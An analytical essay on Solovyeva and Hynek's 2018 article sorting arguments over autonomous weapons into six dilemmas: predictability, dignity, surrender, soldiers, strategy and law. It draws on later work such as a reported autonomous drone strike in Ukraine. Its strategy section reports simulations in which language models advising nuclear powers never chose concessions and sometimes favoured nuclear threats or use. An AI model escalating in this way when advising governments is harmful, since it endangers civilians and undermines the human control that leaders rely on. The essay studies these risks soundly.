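# Solovyeva and Hynek's Six Dilemmas of Autonomous Weapon Systems

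## What the article sets out to do and which weapons it means

Broadly defined, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that can pick out and attack a target that no person has chosen. Since the early 2010s, lawyers, roboticists, philosophers and diplomats have argued over whether states should ban such weapons. In *Going Beyond the "Killer Robots" Debate* (2018), Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek sort the arguments on both sides into six "dilemmas". The article appeared in the *Central European Journal of International and Security Studies* (volume 12, number 3, pages 166 to 208). Solovyeva was then a doctoral candidate at Charles University in Prague, and Hynek was an associate professor specialising in security studies at Charles University and Metropolitan University Prague. Charles University funded the work through a project on the "human-machine nexus" and its implications for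 international order.

The article has 396 endnotes, and nearly every argument in it comes from other writers. Solovyeva and Hynek contribute the selection and arrangement, so a claim in the article is seldom evidence of what they themselves believe.

### The debate in 2018

Much of the dispute concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing how wars are fought. Its rule of distinction obliges attackers to tell combatants and military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. (The wording of proportionality that Solovyeva and Hynek quote comes out backwards: it has the military objective "not excessive with regard to the potential civilian harm", whereas the rule limits the harm.)

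By 2018 more than sixty non-governmental organisations were campaigning for a pre-emptive ban, a treaty that would prohibit AWS before they came into general use. The figure comes from Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and prominent advocate of a ban. Human Rights Watch had made the case in a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, and AI and robotics researchers had published an open letter in 2015. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2021), states began discussing the subject in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and set up a formal group of governmental experts in 2016.

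Opponents of AWS made two kinds of argument. The philosopher Peter Asaro made the deontological argument that killing without human reason, judgement and compassion is immoral whatever the results, and that the law should therefore forbid it. Other objections were consequentialist, holding that AWS would do more harm than good. Guglielmo Tamburrini, the philosopher on whom Solovyeva and Hynek rely here, described the case for a ban as a convergence of both.

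The defenders started from how human soldiers have behaved in war. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that machines might eventually behave better in battle than people do, and that this would create a "moral imperative" to use them. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, warned that a blanket ban carried its own humanitarian risks, since AWS might become more discriminating than the alternatives. Karolina Zawieska, whom the article also cites, reduced the dispute to two opposing assumptions. One side assumes that humans are ethical and robots are not, while the other assumes that humans fail to act ethically and so we need ethical robots.

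### Setting argument against argument

Solovyeva and Hynek observe that each side in the debate over autonomous weapons knows the other's arguments and answers them. They found no detailed and balanced account of the whole exchange, so they set out to write one without taking a side. They also say they don't intend to question the arguments they collect. As a result, the reader learns what has been said for and against a point and who said it, but not which argument is stronger.

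Solovyeva and Hynek compare arguments instead of sorting authors into camps, so they can use a claim wherever it is relevant, whoever made it. For example, most of what the article takes from Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, counts against autonomous weapon systems (AWS). But it also cites his 2016 chapter for a point in their favour, that more accurate targeting may save lives.

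Solovyeva and Hynek also replace the debate's usual headings, such as legality, morality and military utility, with six narrower ones: the predictability of AWS, the dehumanisation of decisions to kill, the depersonalisation of the enemy, the position of soldiers who fight beside machines, strategy, and law. They use "dilemma" to mean a disputed matter with a developed case on each side, rather than the usual forced choice between two bad options. Each dilemma opens with the argument against deployment, divided into several strands, and closes with the counter-argument. They call the whole a "first-order structure" for the debate and invite others to trace the links between the dilemmas, which they had no space to do themselves.

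### A narrow definition

The article's analysis works only if both sides are arguing about the same weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek reject the campaigners' popular name, "killer robots", as emotive, one-sided and analytically unproductive, and choose "autonomous weapon systems" from a long list of more neutral terms. They then combine other writers' phrases into a definition.

The weapon must be fully autonomous, able to operate without human control or supervision in "dynamic, unstructured" or open environments, a condition that comes from the arms-control researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer. The weapon itself must also decide to use lethal force, select the target and fire. It must be capable of offensive use, for which Solovyeva and Hynek cite the 2015 open letter. Finally, it must depend on advances in artificial intelligence. These may include machine learning, so that the weapon's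 behaviour could change with experience, but a weapon running on fixed software could still qualify.

The article opens with two older definitions, both much wider than its own. The Red Cross definition covers weapons that "can independently select and attack targets". The US Department of Defense definition covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further action by a human operator. Neither mentions the surroundings, offensive use or AI. Solovyeva and Hynek do not remark on the difference, but whether autonomous weapons already existed when they wrote depends on which definition is used.

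Autonomous weapon systems (AWS) already existed under the Red Cross definition that Solovyeva and Hynek quote on their first page. The definition comes from an expert meeting held in Geneva in March 2014. According to the meeting's summary, ICRC (2014), weapons with significant autonomy in selecting and attacking targets were already in use. The weapons that did "not yet exist" were a separate class, which some participants called "fully autonomous weapon systems". These would be highly sophisticated machines that determine their own actions, make complex decisions and adapt to their environment. Solovyeva and Hynek's AWS resemble this separate class far more than they resemble the weapons in the quoted definition.

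The American wording also describes weapons in service. It comes from the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which allows human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vessels against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided that they do not select human beings as targets. Most other lethal uses of autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found the definition essentially unchanged, except that it dropped the word "human" before "operator". The revised definition, which Brookings reproduces in a glossary of AI terms, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a person to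 approve each shot, although officials often cite such a rule.

A narrower definition makes sense because a ban on everything in the Pentagon's category would cover missile defences that navies have long relied on, and few people in the debate wanted to ban those. But the narrow definition is a problem for an article built from quotations, because the writers quoted did not all have the same machines in mind. For example, several of the points about soldiers fighting beside AWS come from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Robert Sparrow on the design of unmanned systems, which include remotely piloted ones.

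### Three weapons that fall outside

Solovyeva and Hynek use weapons that existed in 2018 to show where the boundary of AWS lies. The easiest to classify is the Predator, an armed US Air Force drone, which they call semi-autonomous. Such a drone may navigate by itself, but a distant human selects the target, so it is a remotely operated weapon. They prefer to call these aircraft "uninhabited" rather than "unmanned", since somebody is still operating them. According to Heyns, drones allow the people who control lethal force to be elsewhere when it is used, while AWS would also detach them from the decision to fire.

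The Phalanx is a gun on US Navy ships that tracks incoming missiles and can fire at them without an operator's command. Solovyeva and Hynek list it among autonomous systems but exclude it from the article's scope because weapons of its kind are purely defensive, stay in a fixed position, work within tight limits on task and time, and fire mainly at objects. They add, following the political scientist James Walsh, that humans decide when and where to deploy such weapons and can intervene to stop them.

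Some of these reasons are better than others. A gun on a moving ship is "fixed" only in relation to the ship. Humans would also decide when and where to deploy the most advanced AWS imaginable, so that cannot distinguish the gun from AWS. The power to intervene is a real difference, and so is the restriction to incoming missiles, because it means the gun doesn't have to tell a soldier from a civilian.

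The article claims, citing the roboticist Aaron Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn, that defensive systems were the only autonomous robots yet deployed. The Red Cross summary contradicts this. It lists certain "loitering" munitions, which fly over an area, search for targets such as radar installations and attack them with no further human involvement, and it describes that role as offensive. Solovyeva and Hynek never discuss these weapons, and it is unclear whether their definition covers them. A radar-hunting munition is unsupervised and offensive, and it may search a wide area. The definition could exclude it only because its task is simple and it uses no recent AI. But one of the speakers in Geneva pointed out that a weapon need not be highly complex to be autonomous.

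The third case is the SGR-A1, a stationary sentry robot built to replace or assist South Korean guards along the demilitarised zone. It has an unsupervised mode in which, according to Tamburrini, anyone it detects counts as a target. The two best reasons for excluding the Phalanx are therefore weak here, because the sentry targets people and, in this mode, operates without supervision. Solovyeva and Hynek still call it only a precursor to AWS, because it operates in a strictly structured environment that people are forbidden to enter.

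This exclusion depends heavily on where the robot is. Because entry to the zone is prohibited, anybody inside is presumed hostile, and the robot only has to detect a person, without telling combatants from civilians. The presumption could be wrong about a defector or a soldier trying to surrender. If an army moved the same robot, with the same software, to a road that civilians use, the reason for excluding it would disappear, so Solovyeva and Hynek's definition depends partly on how a machine is used.

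### Ukraine, and machines that only advise

Solovyeva and Hynek wrote in 2018 that "fully autonomous robot weapons do not yet exist", a phrase they took from Walsh. This was the common view, but according to the ICRC, one speaker at the 2014 Geneva meeting thought a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets was already possible for anyone willing to accept a high rate of failures and accidents.

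In June 2026 *New Scientist* published a report by Matthew Sparkes that such a weapon had killed people in Ukraine, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Gerald Mako, an affiliate of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, about two years before the report, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). In what the report called "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human involvement in the final decision.

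The Ukrainian government had not confirmed the test when Mako wrote in August 2026, and Mako thought it unlikely to do so. Officially, Ukraine fields no such weapons, and its rules prohibit using AI in the final stage of an interception. The account therefore rests on one developer, who wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones meet every part of Solovyeva and Hynek's definition. Nobody controlled or supervised them once the link was down. They were attacking over a battlefield where anyone might have been moving about, and they used AI to find their targets. They were also cruder than the article leads a reader to expect. A drone ordered to destroy everything only has to detect whether something is there, as the Korean sentry does. The definition requires a machine to select its targets without a human, but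 not to select them well, so a weapon with no capacity for distinction can be fully autonomous.

The claim that AWS do not exist therefore probably went out of date within about six years. The evidence suggests, however, that they are not in regular use. *Small Wars Journal* describes the Ukrainian mission as a one-off. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group that follows the fighting, reported that both Russia and Ukraine had trouble getting machine-learning drones to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025. Both armies instead mass-produced drones that a human pilots through a fibre-optic cable. A treaty concluded now could still be pre-emptive in the sense that matters to campaigners, because it would come before general use.

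The article's definition leaves out a kind of AI that is far more common in war today. This software detects possible targets, identifies them or ranks them by priority, and a person then decides whether to attack. Mako notes that armed forces have used it in Ukraine and in the Iran war. However much of the work the software does, it does not meet the article's definition of an autonomous weapon, or those of the Red Cross and the Pentagon, because a person makes the final decision.

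Opinions differ on how much that last human step matters. Mako argues that the difference "carries real legal weight", because IHL requires human judgement about distinction and proportionality, and because responsibility becomes harder to trace once a machine makes the final choice. The staff of Small Wars Journal, writing two months earlier, thought the difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI-decided" was collapsing. Both can be right, depending on how much judgement the commander exercises. The definition does not distinguish between a commander who studies each recommendation and rejects some of them and one who exercises very little judgement, approving a long list as fast as the software produces it. Several of the objections that Solovyeva and Hynek collect against AWS, above all those about human judgement, apply almost as strongly to the second commander.

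## Predictability, human judgement and the dignity of those killed

An autonomous weapon patrolling a village road might meet a man with a rifle, who could be a fighter, a civilian carrying a gun for protection, or a soldier who wants to surrender. Solovyeva and Hynek's dilemma about predictability concerns what the weapon will do to him. Their dilemma about dehumanisation concerns the loss of a human deciding whether he lives, and the one about depersonalisation concerns what the weapon reduces him to when it kills him.

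### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

The argument from unpredictability starts with the programmers' choice between fixing the rules of a weapon's behaviour in advance and letting the weapon revise them as it gains experience. Solovyeva and Hynek collect objections to both options.

The legal scholar Tim McFarland points out that fixed rules contain only what the programmers knew or imagined when they wrote them. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney wrote in a 2008 report for the US Navy that nobody can program a robot for every eventuality, least of all in war. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests one rule by which a machine might find enemy troops: treat any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm as a soldier. A machine following this rule would treat the man on the road as a soldier whether he was a fighter or a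 civilian, and would do the same with a villager standing next to somebody else's rifle. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz writes that a computer has trouble telling which facts are relevant, and that its internal picture of people and objects may not match the real ones.

A weapon that learns might cope better with unforeseen situations, but its programmers would no longer know what rules it followed. Leveringhaus (2022) asks in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* how anyone could be certain that an armed robot would not learn to treat children in general as threats after one child threw a rock at it. Some writers discussed in Solovyeva and Hynek's article go much further and imagine super-intelligent machines that overwrite the laws of war in their own programming, or even a "robot revolution". The case against learning weapons does not need these scenarios, because the robot in Leveringhaus's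 example is not very intelligent.

Other sources of unpredictability affect both designs. Lin, Bekey and Abney note that a robot's program may have millions of lines, written by teams in which no one knows the whole program, so its parts interact in untested ways. Klincewicz adds that hackers can exploit the bugs. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, raises the possibility of an enemy seizing control of a weapon and turning it on civilians or the side that deployed it. People may not have time to correct any of this, because according to Sharkey a machine decides in nanoseconds, while a person needs at least hundreds of milliseconds. Sharkey also argues that when a device meets a hostile one running unknown software, the result is "scientifically impossible to predict".

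### Makers, orders and surprises

One reply is that none of this is new. Weapons from the catapult onwards have malfunctioned, militants have hacked Predator drones, and human soldiers are unpredictable too. (Solovyeva and Hynek take the point about malfunctions from the same page of Schmitt's 2013 article as the danger of hijacking.)

Leveringhaus finds three flaws in the comparison with soldiers. Autonomous weapons would not directly replace soldiers, so soldiers would go on making their own mistakes. Machines are also unlikely to perform better than soldiers with present technology, and a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than one soldier. The doubt about performance dates from 2022, and better software could remove it, but the point about damage would remain. Solovyeva and Hynek do not mention that soldiers mostly err one at a time, whereas every machine that runs a faulty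 program has the same fault.

The other reply is that these machines never escape human control. Schmitt writes that a fully autonomous system is "never completely human-free". McFarland argues that a computer only runs its software, so the programmer has already made any choice the machine appears to make. He says the same of machines that adapt, tracing their behaviour to "the minds of their developers". Others point out that the weapon would operate under orders, like any soldier.

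Robillard (2017) argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that either the machine is a genuine agent, which bears responsibility for what it does and may have rights, or the decisions belong to the people who built and deployed it. He rejects any middle position, and in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) he says it is incoherent to suppose that a machine could make real decisions without being responsible for them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues similarly, on legal grounds, that only an agent can "attack" and that an autonomous weapon merely executes processes for the person who deployed it.

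A program can do exactly what its code specifies and still surprise its author. Someone who writes a good chess program usually can't predict its next move, and may well lose to it. In his notes to *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), McFarland concedes that programs can be unpredictable. He writes that training a system on examples is "error-prone" because real situations always differ from the examples, and he quotes two engineers who say that a system becomes harder to predict as its autonomy increases. Robillard accepts that a weapon's output may diverge from what each of its makers intended, but he attributes this to the ordinary blind spots of collective work.

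So the reply is about responsibility, which Solovyeva and Hynek treat under law, and it does not solve the problem of prediction. Leveringhaus connects the two. Programmers cannot foresee everything the weapon will do, but they can foresee that it will do something unforeseen, so deploying it among civilians may be reckless. On this view, people are responsible because they knew the weapon was unpredictable.

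The reply is also hard to reconcile with the article's requirement that AWS can operate "without human control or supervision". A few pages later Solovyeva and Hynek report McFarland's view that it is fundamentally incorrect to describe autonomous systems in almost exactly those words, and they don't comment on the conflict. Taken literally, McFarland's view would mean that nothing meets the definition. The way to save the definition is to separate control in advance, which people exercise when they write the software and set the mission, from control at the moment of attack, which they give up. But the critics were worried about the moment of attack, and control in advance extends to that moment only if the weapon is predictable.

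The recent article *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives a better answer. It argues that a weapon's reliability can only be stated for a particular task, place and user. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often for a marine who keeps it clean. The article also distinguishes misbehaviour from unpredictability. An anti-radiation missile generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area, even if that source is civilian. The missile is predictable, and the fault lies with whoever fired it where civilians were transmitting. The article adds that opaque systems can also be reliable, and gives military assault dogs as an example.

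*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies the same idea to the law. A weapon has to be predictable enough for the particular mission, and commanders can make it more predictable by restricting its targets, its ammunition and the area it covers. This works well for a weapon that hunts submarines. It helps less on the village road, because Solovyeva and Hynek's AWS must be able to operate in open, unstructured surroundings, which are the hardest to reproduce in a test. A commander who followed the advice would often have to avoid using the weapon there.

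### Mercy, anger and honour

Even a perfectly predictable machine would feel nothing for the person it targets. Human Rights Watch and the political scientist Srđan Korać argue that empathy, guilt and a reluctance to kill restrain soldiers but not machines. Heyns spoke of a "deprivation of hope", because that person could not hope for mercy.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replies that a soldier's capacity for mercy should make no difference if he never shows it. That is plausible when the soldier shoots his victim anyway. But nobody knows beforehand whether the soldier will show mercy, and even a small chance of it matters to the man he might shoot.

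Leveringhaus bases what he calls the Argument from Human Agency on the fact that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy, even under orders. A person at the trigger can still revise the decision to kill, whereas an autonomous weapon that has picked a human target will carry out its programming. He argues this even though he had accepted, in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), that such weapons only execute their programmers' targeting decisions. He does not think that enemy combatants have a right to be spared, but he thinks something is lost when nobody can spare them. In his view, a large enough saving in lives could outweigh that loss.

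A soldier's power to refuse an order matters most when the order is illegal. If a commander tells soldiers to kill everyone on the road, a soldier may disobey. Lin, Bekey and Abney, like Johnson and Axinn, treat the loss of this safeguard as an argument against AWS.

Arkin argues that a machine's lack of emotion is an advantage. Human beings have a "dismal record" of ethical behaviour in battle, he says, partly because of fear, anger, frustration and the desire for revenge, which machines don't feel. A machine could also monitor the soldiers around it and report their misconduct. The argument about emotion is a good one in the case of the man on the road, because a frightened soldier may shoot him to be on the safe side, while a machine has no life to protect and can wait.

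However, anger is only one cause of wrongful killing. The lawyer Benjamin Kastan doubted that a robot could distinguish a man carrying an AK-47 from a man carrying a walking stick, and a machine that confuses the two will kill the wrong man without any anger. Solovyeva and Hynek quote the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who suggests that a machine programmed never to break the laws of war would be incapable of breaking them, but their discussion of predictability did not settle whether anyone can write such a program. Solovyeva and Hynek say at the outset that predictability underlies the other dilemmas, but they do not apply the point to Arkin, so a reader who turned straight to this dilemma would find his case stronger than it is. The absence of anger also does not help when a commander orders a crime, because the machine will carry out the order.

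The argument from military honour adds little. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens observes that machines cannot go beyond the call of duty, and Johnson and Axinn observe that a robot follows orders without knowing what a sacrifice is. Gregory and Diana Noone reply that roughly 99 per cent of combatants do not want glory and would rather finish the mission with as few casualties as possible. This doesn't fully answer the argument, because a soldier can behave honourably without wanting glory. But it is hard to see why the man on the road should care about the machine's honour unless honour includes taking a risk to spare him, in which case the argument is again about mercy.

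### Recognising surrender

Soldiers bring judgement as well as emotion to an encounter. Asaro argues that law is by nature incomplete and needs human interpretation, and Heyns argues that war often calls for qualitative judgements. Surrender tests both claims, because it turns a lawful target into a protected person within seconds. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must spare anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he stops fighting and does not try to escape.

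Sparrow expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for machines for decades. It is easier to detect a soldier than to detect that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up. The signals also differ between countries and types of unit, so the machine has to recognise the intention behind them. Surrender can also be faked. If the machine always spares people who raise their hands, fighters can raise them until it has gone and then resume fighting. If it discounts the signal, it may kill someone who meant it. The machine probably cannot take prisoners either. Sparrow thinks that a man who surrendered to it in good faith, with no human unit nearby to take him into custody, could pick up his rifle again after a reasonable time.

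*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law does not require anyone to read minds. The man must make his intention clear, for example by laying down his rifle and raising his hands. According to the article, machines can reliably recognise such gestures, and some autonomous platforms already have this capability. Computer vision has improved enormously since 2015, and the later article is probably right about perception. Feigned and ambiguous surrenders are harder to identify from gestures alone.

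If the man makes no gesture, he may still be a civilian. In case of doubt the law presumes that he is, so the article would have the machine hold its fire until he takes a direct part in the fighting, for instance by aiming at soldiers. Human troops who cannot tell fighters from villagers must follow the same rule. This restraint has military disadvantages. Sparrow considered a similar rule, under which machines could attack only enemies who were firing, and predicted that enemies would soon learn to stop firing whenever a machine came within range. The machine would also hold its fire against a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by telephone, though both may be lawful targets.

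Sparrow describes three possible standards for how often the machine may be wrong: it could be as good as soldiers really are, as good as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or close to perfect. He doesn't choose between them. Arkin relies on the lowest, since he compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave. Someone who believes that a surrendering man has a right not to be attacked will probably want the machine to do better than the average soldier.

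### Killed by a general rule

An autonomous weapon might make no mistake and kill a fighter who has not surrendered and whom the law permits it to attack. The dilemma about depersonalisation is whether killing him this way still wrongs him. It is easy to confuse with the dilemma about dehumanisation, and Solovyeva and Hynek bring up the right to surrender in both. But dehumanisation concerns who decides to kill, while depersonalisation concerns how the killers come to see the person they kill.

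Part of the objection is that autonomous weapons distance people from the act of killing. Heyns calls lethal force "an intensely personal affair" in which someone has always been present and made the decision. Korać argues that lethal robots would strip the enemy of every human attribute, reducing them to objects without moral value.

McFarland observes that the people who define a weapon's behaviour in advance make general choices, which replace a soldier's decision about a particular person in a particular place. Heyns calls the result "death by algorithm". Perišić (2025) reports in *Killed by Robot or Human* that several critics have compared such a weapon to a mousetrap, which kills whatever sets it off.

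Critics usually describe the wrong in terms of human dignity. Perišić, a Croatian law professor, takes a minimum agreed meaning of dignity from Kant, that every human being has an inherent worth they cannot forfeit by their behaviour. Heyns used the idea to move the debate from whether machines can choose lawful targets to whether they should. Writers disagree about whose dignity is at risk. Birnbacher considers civilians the only serious candidates, because soldiers know what to expect and can usually opt out. This is hardly true of conscripts. Perišić answers that if dignity is inherent, soldiers have it too. She adds that the people who use the weapon may damage their own dignity by handing over a moral decision.

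The defenders reply that war has never been dignified. Scharre sees nothing more dignified in being mown down by a machine gun or burned alive in an explosion than in being killed by an autonomous weapon. Leveringhaus compares autonomous weapons with mortars. The programmer decides that the weapon will attack enemy combatants, and the weapon only selects which ones. When a soldier fires a mortar shell at enemy positions, which combatants it hits is a matter of chance, and Leveringhaus does not think that the shell violates the dignity of those it kills. NATO's bomber pilots in the Kosovo war flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. Either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of them does.

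This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts artillery, but the analogy is incomplete. An autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, matches a person to a profile and kills him because he fits, so Perišić's complaint that such weapons reduce people to data points applies to it but not to artillery. It is far from obvious that being killed after being checked against a profile is worse than being killed without a check, and a civilian would presumably rather be checked.

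Perišić also rejects the blunter reply that it makes no difference what kills people, since they are dead either way. She says the law already protects dignity in dying, and even after death. However, she finds that most writers who resist the dignity argument admit that AWS might violate dignity, and only doubt that this justifies a total ban.

The last reply is that accuracy saves lives, which even Heyns grants. Arkin sees AWS as the next generation of precision-guided munitions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* offers a hypothetical case. An army wants to destroy an enemy command centre in a city, and five to ten civilians are usually in the building. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The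 article argues that if the bomb is lawful then so is the drone, and that the army would be breaking the law if it chose the bomb.

The conclusion depends on the alternative being a bomb, since soldiers who entered the building might see that the cleaner was holding a mop. The example also shows why better accuracy does not satisfy everyone. The bomb kills the cleaner because she is near a target, while the drone kills her because it mistakes her for one. The article finds no legal difference, since the attacker's intention and objective are the same in both cases. For somebody who shares Heyns's view, this difference is a large part of what is wrong with the drone, but avoiding it means accepting several more civilian deaths.

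Perišić hopes that human control can reconcile the two sides. Under her proposal, a person with enough time, training and information would always be able to approve or reject a target, although she admits that operators tend to trust the machine over their own judgement. But the proposal does more to restore human judgement than to protect the dignity of the person killed, because an operator who only checks that someone fits the target profile treats that person much as the machine did.

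## Fellow soldiers, strategy and law

The arguments so far were about the person an autonomous weapon might kill. Solovyeva and Hynek's other three dilemmas are about the soldiers who fight beside such a weapon, the states that deploy it and the law that is supposed to govern both.

### Soldiers beside machines

Heyns expected AWS to join human soldiers, at least at first, rather than replace them. The argument against deployment, which comes largely from Sparrow's 2009 paper on unmanned systems, is that the machines may put those soldiers in more danger. A government might start a war believing that machines will do all the fighting. If the software fails, or the enemy does something the machines cannot handle, people will have to fight in a war that might not otherwise have begun. A unit that relies on a robot for some task is also exposed when the robot breaks down. Scharre adds that people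 tend to trust automated systems too much.

Soldiers may also risk their lives for the machine. Lin, Bekey and Abney put the price of one military robot at $100,000 to millions of dollars, and a robot may also carry valuable intelligence. Sparrow therefore worries that commanders will risk soldiers' lives to defend, service or recover one. According to Sharkey, some soldiers are willing to take such risks themselves because they come to see robots as fellow warriors. The price argument applies better to a large ground vehicle than to a small attack drone, which armies expect to lose.

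Lin, Bekey and Abney also warn that a robot might refuse a legitimate order that conflicts with its program. Its cameras might damage trust within the unit, since soldiers who know that it is recording them may support each other less. In the dilemma about dehumanisation, the same recording counts in favour of AWS because Arkin hopes it will reduce misconduct. Recording could have both effects, and an army would have to find out which was larger.

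The reply starts with Heyns's view that unmanned systems are developed mainly to protect an army's own people. Machines can take over the most dangerous missions. Arkin also expects less psychological harm, including fewer suicides among serving soldiers. Both sides also use friendly fire as an argument. Kastan warns that a robot that cannot tell targets apart may be highly prone to shooting its own side, while Klincewicz notes that exhausted or disturbed soldiers already do this and that machines might do it less.

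Both sides appeal to the safety of one's own troops, so the disagreement is largely empirical. An army could compare casualties in units with and without machines, but it would have to include missions that commanders attempted only because they had machines, or it would miss Sparrow's main point. Evidence is thin even on the narrower question of trust. Brookings' *Trust but verify* noted that existing studies of Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI were more descriptive than experimental, and could not show what makes soldiers trust a machine partner in war.

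### Losing control of a war

The dilemma about strategy starts with what the American political theorist Heather Roff called the "Strategic Robot Problem". As Korać summarises it, people could lose control of military operations, or even of a whole war, if they let robots decide independently at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. The physicist Mark Gubrud adds that events could easily spiral out of control when machines make decisions at inhuman speed.

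A government might also stop understanding its own strategy. Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne argued in a 2016 article that people fight for social goals, which are hard to measure and change as a war develops, whereas machines are better at pursuing measurable goals. A machine ordered to hold a hill might keep holding it after the government had decided that a ceasefire mattered more.

Ayoub and Payne also supply part of the reply, writing that strategy "will retain its inevitable human flavour" as long as people take part in making it, and that AI may even improve their decisions. Scharre suggests that leaders could gain control in a crisis, because machines do exactly what their programs specify, while people sometimes deviate from orders. Critics worried about this same obedience in cases where the order was a crime.

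The objection is about a different machine from the one in the article's definition. A weapon can find and attack its own targets without deciding the war's aims. Software that advises a president might shape strategy, but the definition excludes it because it doesn't attack anything.

Researchers have begun to test software in that role. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models' options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models scenarios written by experts. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that favoured a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across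 the models. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

Newer models have replaced most of these, and a simulation may be a poor guide to how a model would advise a real government. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, wrote that nobody yet knows what causes such behaviour. But Scharre's hope of tighter control does not extend to software that gives different answers to the same question.

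### Speed and accidental war

The military case for AWS starts with what military writers call force multiplication. Lin, Bekey and Abney expect one robot to do the work of many soldiers, and even Sharkey, who wants a ban, wrote that a single soldier could initiate a large robot attack from the ground and the air. AWS would also react faster than people. They would need no constant radio link, so an enemy could not stop them by jamming it, and they would avoid the delay that slows a remote pilot on the other side of the world. The fighting in Ukraine shows how much jamming matters, although some pilots there avoid it by steering drones through a fibre-optic cable.

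Speed also worries critics. Sharkey imagines two states' supersonic or hypersonic systems reacting to each other and starting a war before anyone has time to intervene. Sparrow points out that a state facing such systems would have less time to judge whether an attack was under way, and might mobilise early to be safe.

Payne's simulation included a related kind of accident. The program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the 21 games happened this way. In both cases, though, the model had already chosen a drastic step, so the escalation was well advanced before the accident.

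Accidents become more likely as more states acquire fast weapons. Sparrow argued in 2007 that once one nation could deploy AWS, all others would have a powerful incentive to follow. The 2015 open letter predicted that AWS would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare or costly raw materials. Other writers expect them to reach terrorists and criminal cartels. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, counted at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries and considered worldwide availability inevitable. The prediction about proliferation looks sound, although many of those munitions are simpler than the weapons Solovyeva and Hynek define.

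### Fewer casualties, more wars?

The legal scholar Markus Wagner writes that the political consequences of casualties are a significant reason why wars are not more common. If machines are lost instead of soldiers, governments may fight more readily. Heyns feared that the public would gradually lose interest and leave the use of force as "a largely financial or diplomatic question".

Solovyeva and Hynek list the same fact among the advantages of AWS. They say that sending machines instead of friends and relatives may remove what Hin-Yan Liu, another legal scholar, calls "the democratic resistance to military deployment". Their endnotes cite the same page of Wagner's article for both the warning and the advantage. Whether removing that resistance is good depends on the war, since it would make it easier for a government to stop a massacre abroad but also to seize its neighbour's oil.

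The best evidence on the threshold for using force comes from remotely operated drones. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make leaders more willing to use force but make the resulting incidents less likely to escalate. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes one of the wargames behind this argument, in which teams responded to the downing of an American aircraft. All three teams that had lost a crew approved retaliatory strikes, while none of the four that had lost a drone did, although all four thought some response was necessary.

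Seven teams is a small sample. Alnajar, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's book, sums up its thesis as "more but milder conflicts" and cites a survey in which officers were five times more likely to shoot down an unmanned aircraft than an equally threatening crewed one. Alnajar's main complaint is that Lin-Greenberg never works out whether total violence goes up or down.

An AWS has nobody on board either, so its loss should prompt similar restraint. But the wargame tested only how people react to losing a machine, not how a state reacts when a machine has killed its citizens without anyone choosing them as targets. Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of greater autonomy as an open question, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

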